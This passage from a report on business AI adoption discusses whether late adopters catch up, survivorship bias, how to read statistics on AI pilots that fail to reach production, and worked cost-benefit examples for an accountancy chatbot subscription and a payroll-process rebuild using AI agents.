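Even a perfect comparison of users and non-users would not show whether latecomers catch up. Suppose AI raises a firm's output by 4% in its first year of use and no further after that. In 2025, a firm that started in 2023 is 4% ahead of one that hasn't started. If the second firm starts in 2026, it catches up a year later. If the gain instead grows by 4% every year, the second firm stays three years behind permanently. A study comparing users with non-users through 2025 might find the same average gain in both cases.

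To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare early and late starters after both had used AI for some time, and include the firms that failed. Hoppe describes research by Golder and Tellis on 50 product markets, which counted failed pioneers as well as survivors. Earlier studies had left out the failures. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and late entrants were more successful on average. This research was about launching new products, so it does not apply directly to a firm's choice of internal tools, but the same omission affects evidence about AI. For example, McElheran and colleagues found stronger growth among early AI users in manufacturing, but their finding covers only the businesses that survived.

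Some gaps between firms may still last. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimated that adopting remote work led firms to adopt more generative AI later, because one reorganisation prepared them for the next. Its author warns that firms on diverging paths may have persistent differences in productivity. If so, latecomers lack the habit of reorganising, which a firm could acquire without being first to buy AI.

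Experience also seems to spread inside firms. McElheran and colleagues found that plants that didn't use AI were an estimated 40% more productive if other plants in the same firm did. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss at adopting plants, so it is no more likely to be typical. But it suggests that a firm with several offices can learn from a trial in one of them.

### Why most pilots stop

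Widely circulated figures on failed AI pilots rarely mean what the headlines suggest. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) covers a survey of more than 3,000 executives. Blake's *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (2026) describes Deloitte's 25% as a share of organisations, not of pilots. The two shares can be very different, because a company with 40 pilots counts once in a share of organisations and 40 times in a share of pilots.

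The 95% in Blake's title comes from the MIT study described earlier, which measured effects on profit rather than how many pilots reached production. Blake's *Only 21% of Enterprise AI Initiatives Scale to Production* (2026) gives a lower rate than Deloitte's, taken from Parloa, a company that sells AI for customer service. Parloa's figure counts only initiatives that both reached production and produced measurable returns, and the company has an interest in telling businesses that they need help.

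Pilots can be worthwhile even if most of them fail. Suppose each pilot costs 50 and a successful one leads to a system worth 500 more than the system itself costs. Ten pilots cost 500, so one success in ten is enough to break even. If all of a firm's pilots reach production, the firm is probably testing only what it already knew would work, or ignoring the results.

The reason the other pilots stopped matters more. A pilot that ends because the system made too many mistakes has served its purpose. But in Blake's account of the MIT study, organisational failures were more to blame than the AI models. The article also cites a 2026 report by Everest Group and Lean Solutions Group, in which only 26% of organisations had formally decided who was accountable for AI and only 19% had significantly redesigned work around it. A firm cannot expand a successful pilot if nobody has the authority to change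 how a department works.

Cost is a growing obstacle to AI adoption. About 20% of respondents to McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share whose organisations were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share that attributed any operating profit to it stayed at about 37%. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with AI coding tools.

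These surveys don't follow individual pilots, so they can't show how many stopped for good reasons. Some companies may run pilots for show, in which case no result would lead them to deploy the system or abandon it. Blake cites a survey by the AI company WRITER in which three-quarters of executives admitted that their AI strategy was more for show.

### A firm buying a subscription

Suppose the accountancy firm is considering a chatbot subscription for its 40 accountants. Five hours of training each, at $50 an hour, costs $10,000 in total, which the firm can't recover. The firm expects to gain $30,000 a year after paying the monthly fees. It also expects next year's frontier to be 1.8 times today's. The upgrade share is 0.9 because the provider updates the product. The discount rate is 10%.

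In the two-period model, starting now is worth about $67,000 and waiting a year is worth $40,000. A year-long pilot that cost $3,000 and raised the later gain by 10% would be worth $42,000. Even if the product never improved, starting now would be worth $47,000. A pilot isn't useful here because the firm loses too much by waiting and has too little at risk.

The $30,000 figure could be far too high, but starting now remains the best choice as long as the gain is more than about $4,000 a year, or $100 per accountant. The firm can check after three months by comparing the time its accountants spend on similar jobs with and without the chatbot, including time spent correcting mistakes. If the gain doesn't cover the fees, the firm should cancel.

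### A firm rebuilding a core process

Now suppose a payroll company wants to rebuild its whole payroll process around AI agents. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Rebuilding costs 1,000 and earns 150 in the first year. A system built today and never upgraded would be worth 800 from next year on. One built next year would be worth 1,600 if the tools improve a lot and 900 if they improve a little, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A pilot would cost 50, and the company would learn enough from it to make a later system worth 10% more.

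The company may also be unsure whether AI agents can work with its clients' records, which are full of exceptions. The last column of the table assumes a one-in-three chance that the agents can't, in which case the system would be worth nothing. The company could find out only by running a pilot or doing the rebuild itself.

| Choice | Records known to be usable | One-in-three chance they are not |
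|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, upgrade share 0.2 | −41 | −361 |
| Deploy now, upgrade share 0.8 | 205 | −197 |
| Wait a year | 273 | 30 |
| Pilot for a year | 295 | 180 |

The pilot is only slightly better than waiting if the company is sure about the records. If the company is unsure, the pilot is worth 150 more than waiting, because it prevents the company from spending 1,000 on a system that can't work. Tewari's model leaves out this benefit, since its pilots only build capability. For a firm with an untested process, finding out whether the system works may be the main reason to run a pilot.

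The risk of losing business to rivals could justify skipping the pilot, but the loss would have to be large. With an upgrade share of 0.8 and usable records, a year's delay would have to lose the company more than 91 in business. If the company is unsure whether its records are usable, the loss would have to exceed 377. A firm that is rushing because its competitors are should therefore first ask how sure it is that the system will work.

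### When to commit and when to stop

The payroll company can set its conditions before the pilot starts. It might run the agents on last year's payrolls, for which it knows the correct results, and measure how much staff time they save after all checking and correction. It can also estimate the upgrade share by replacing the AI model halfway through the pilot. If the replacement takes two days, a full system can probably keep up with new models, but if it takes two months, the company should expect to miss much of the later progress and require a larger gain from the model it has.

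At the end of the year, the company should rebuild if the system is clearly worth more than the 1,000 it costs. A value of 1,010 would not be enough, because the option to wait another year also has value. Someone must also have the authority to change how the departments involved work. Otherwise the company may pay for the system and keep the old process running beside it.

The company should stop the pilot if the agents can't handle the records, or if the system would not be worth 1,000 even with the improvement the company can reasonably expect. The decision is harder when the pilot's result is disappointing but unclear. Suppose the system now looks to be worth 950, and the company could extend the pilot for 20. If the extension has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the system is worth 1,150, the extension is worth only 15 on average, less than the 20 it costs. The company should therefore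 stop, regardless of the 50 it has already spent on the pilot.

Once a system is running, the test becomes easier to pass. Suppose the rebuilt process saves 120 a year and costs 70 a year to run. The company will probably never recover its 1,000, but it should keep the system until a replacement would gain it more than 50 a year after switching costs. If the savings fall below 70 and nobody expects them to rise again, the company should switch the system off, however much it paid to build it.
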